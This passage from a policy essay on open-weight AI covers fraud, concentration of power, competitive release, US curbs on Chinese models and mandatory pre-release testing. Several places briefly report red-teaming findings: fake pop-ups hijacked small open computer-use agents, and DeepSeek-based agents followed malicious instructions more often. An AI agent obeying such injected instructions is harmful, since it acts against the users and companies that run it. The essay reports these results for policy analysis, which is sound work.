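A filter that strict would probably also block many legitimate messages. Defenders can take less selective measures, but some of the burden falls on their customers. The Record reported on 12 November 2026 that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. This could inconvenience a disabled customer whose agent fills in the booking form.

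Open weights probably help defenders against fraud less than they helped Hugging Face. A bank's main advantage is its record of past payments, and it is large enough to get vetted access to a closed model. Individual victims need help most. A small model on a pensioner's phone could in principle read each message and warn of a scam without uploading private conversations. But fake pop-ups nearly always fooled the small open agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, so today's small models may not spot scams reliably.

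Apart from a pandemic, sorting stolen files is the worst case in the table for defenders, because a better model is of little use to a company after the theft.

To find out who gains from publishing computer-use agents, banks and websites could compare fraud losses and fake accounts before and after a capable agent becomes downloadable. If losses rose only where checks were weak, better checks would be a reasonable response, but if they rose everywhere, there would be a stronger case for offering such agents only through hosted services. Fraud has many other causes, though, so one release would rarely give a clear result.

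### Whether openness spreads power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a political case for openness. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, or whether everyone will have it. He calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety. The letter's signatories make the related argument that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers.

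There is some evidence for this concern. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on the US government's orders, all their customers lost access at once. Open models have also given customers an alternative. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API.

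But the companies that make this argument mostly keep their best models closed. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google generally do not publish the weights of their most advanced models. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 while that was its most advanced model, but released them only after introducing the stronger, closed Muse Wonder. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta committed to publishing only some of its models. Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether the company meets them.

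Zuckerberg's position has moved back and forth. In 2024 he wrote that open source was necessary to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, according to Fortune (2025). But in July 2025 he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan suggests that the renewed emphasis on openness may help Meta regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals', and that Meta probably hopes this openness will win support from users and government.

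It would be unfair to dismiss the argument as hypocrisy, because publishing the second-best model still limits what a company can charge for the best one. But if Zuckerberg fears the power that comes from having the strongest model, this competition does much less to limit it. Large open models also need expensive chips, so some of the power passes to chip makers and cloud companies, several of which signed the letter. Openness also does nothing to stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a powerful model for its army and police, which is Amodei's main worry.

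Open models that read images can widen the power gap between institutions and individuals. Everyone can download the same model, but only a state or a large company has a city's camera footage or millions of intercepted messages to run it on. Anthropic banned the consultant behind Mali's surveillance platform, but the ban protected nobody there because the platform ran on local models.

Agents that operate screens are more likely to help individuals. A person could have an agent compare prices, cancel a subscription or copy their messages out of a social network, even if the website offered no easy way to do so. A small open agent would do this without sending data to an AI company. Websites could still block it, as United's decision shows, so the customer's gain depends partly on whether the law lets businesses refuse agents.

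The argument about power would be easier to judge if we knew whether customers can in practice switch models within weeks, whether closed providers cut prices after an open rival appears, and how far published models trail withheld ones. If the gap in ordinary office work were a few months, customers would have a real alternative. If it grew to several years, open models would mainly make routine work cheaper.

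### Whether restraint achieves anything when others publish

A developer that worries about misuse may still decide to publish because a competitor will soon publish something similar. Suppose that the release would cause harm at a rate of $h$ per month and bring benefits at a rate of $b$, measured in the same units, and that a competitor will publish an equivalent after $T$ months. If the developer holds back until then, the net gain to society is

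$$(h - b)\,T.$$

A short wait makes this number small but does not change its sign. The argument that others will publish in four months is therefore a reason to expect little from restraint, but it does not show that publishing is harmless. The formula leaves out what defenders do with the time. If banks tighten their checks during those four months, restraint also reduces harm after the competitor's release. The formula also leaves out the customers a developer loses by waiting, which may explain why companies find the argument so attractive.

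The competitor may also never publish. In an invented example, five developers could each release an equivalent model within six months, and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If one of them decides not to publish, the chance falls only to 76%. If a law or an agreement stops four of them, it falls to 30%. When there are many competitors, one developer's restraint achieves little unless most of the others also hold back. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. A release by one company may push another to publish, and a delay may make it easier for others to wait.

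A recent case in hacking suggests that withholding a dangerous model can gain defenders about five months. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Z.AI's newest open model was comparable in building attacks to Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is long enough to repair many software flaws but, on Amodei's estimate, far too short to develop defences against a new virus.

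Keeping weights private may not stop competitors from catching up if they can use the model through an API. They can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei says that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. The signatories defend distillation as a common and often legitimate technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction. A closed developer that wants to delay others therefore has to control access to its model's outputs as well as its weights.

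The first developer to release a capability cannot argue that it is already public. Z.AI was in this position with GLM-5.3. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. After that release, another developer with a similar model could reasonably say that releasing it would add little. The first release therefore deserves more testing and a longer delay than the second, even if the two models are identical.

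The argument that others will publish anyway is already strong for reading invoices or completing short web tasks. Anyone can download Fara1.5, MolmoWeb or GUI-Owl, so withholding another agent of the same quality would protect few people. The argument is weaker for long desktop tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly three times as many whole tasks on OSWorld 2.0 as Muse Spark 1.2, so a developer that published a model as good as Opus 5 would probably be first by a wide margin. For working out where a photograph was taken, the argument is stronger than for long desktop tasks but weaker than for invoices and short web tasks, because Kimi K3 is already fairly good at it.

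A developer can also be the first to release a model that runs on a laptop and has a skill that only large open models had before. Fraudsters would then no longer need to rent chips or use a host that might notice them.

Researchers could test the general claim by recording, for each skill, when the first open model reached a given level and how long the second took to reach it. If the second usually followed within weeks, one developer's restraint would matter little. Longer gaps would suggest that developers have more influence than they admit.

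### Restricting Chinese models

Most of the US proposals concern models from China, not open weights in general.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Trade restrictions on several Chinese AI labs | Considered |
| July 2026 | Procurement limits and security warnings to discourage use | Under discussion |
| October 2026 | Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | Adopted |
| November 2026 | Public disclosure by US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
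| November 2026 | Wider ban in federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two House chairs |

ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the first two. The trade restriction would have put the labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List and effectively blocked American access to their technology without a licence. The disclosure plan would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hope disclosure would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

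The House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that a model could be harder to trace because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. In a July letter to DoorDash, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they had accepted that companies have practical reasons to choose these models, including lower cost and less dependence on a few providers. One of their 12 recommendations is a national programme to build competitive American open models.

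Uren supports that programme but finds the report vague about the specific risks of using Chinese models. He says the report's warning about problems that ordinary tests might miss probably applies to any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is sensible whichever country the model comes from.

Amodei also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argues that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without preventing attacks. Anthropic is one of those companies, so this part of his argument goes against his commercial interest. He prefers tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation, both of which would also help Anthropic.

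The chairs could argue more strongly from computer-use agents than they do from stolen secrets or dependence, because an agent can harm the company that runs it. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than American ones. A hospital or power company would have good reason to avoid such an agent. But testing an agent is a better guide to its safety than its model's country of origin, since the pop-ups that hijacked Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also worked in most runs on small open models from Google and Meta. A rule requiring any agent with access to sensitive systems to pass a hijacking test would address the danger more directly.

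Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security consider procurement rules and published security findings more workable.

### Broader limits and mandatory testing

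The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to restricting open models as a category. It argues that limits would harm innovation and liberty more than open models currently harm security, and that open and closed models suit different purposes. It also warns that a government could use control over a few closed systems to interfere with access to information. That concern is reasonable, especially after the Fable 5 order. But the institute says little about the main reason to treat open models differently, which is that a developer cannot recall their weights or monitor their use. It also wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face.

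The British law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but expects limits on access to favour large AI companies and to fail against sophisticated attackers. Such limits might work better against less sophisticated criminals, who matter more for fraud than for espionage.

Amodei's alternative is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants to use the results to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. This approach is more consistent than a rule based on a model's country. To cover a closed model that is dangerous in its own developer's hands, the tests would also have to come before internal use.

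Whether a testing requirement amounts to a ban depends on what happens when a model fails. Only a closed developer can add safeguards on its own servers and try again, so the same pass mark would keep more open models off the market. That may be justified, but it would also benefit Anthropic, a closed developer. An independent body would need to set the pass mark and test open models with their refusals removed.

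Mandatory tests of this kind would miss much of the misuse that depends on reading and clicking, because fraud, surveillance and bulk accounts are not among Amodei's three risks. Small agents like GUI-Owl would probably be exempt as well, despite GUI-Owl's record on harmful phone tasks. Regulators could add tests for these skills, but a capability threshold low enough to cover small agents would also bring in hundreds of small developers, who could least afford the tests. For small agents, stronger checks at banks and websites would probably prevent more harm at a lower cost.

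Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Governments might also agree to test for fraud, since their own citizens lose money to it. They seem much less likely to agree to test for surveillance, because state agencies are among the main users of the models that such tests would restrict.
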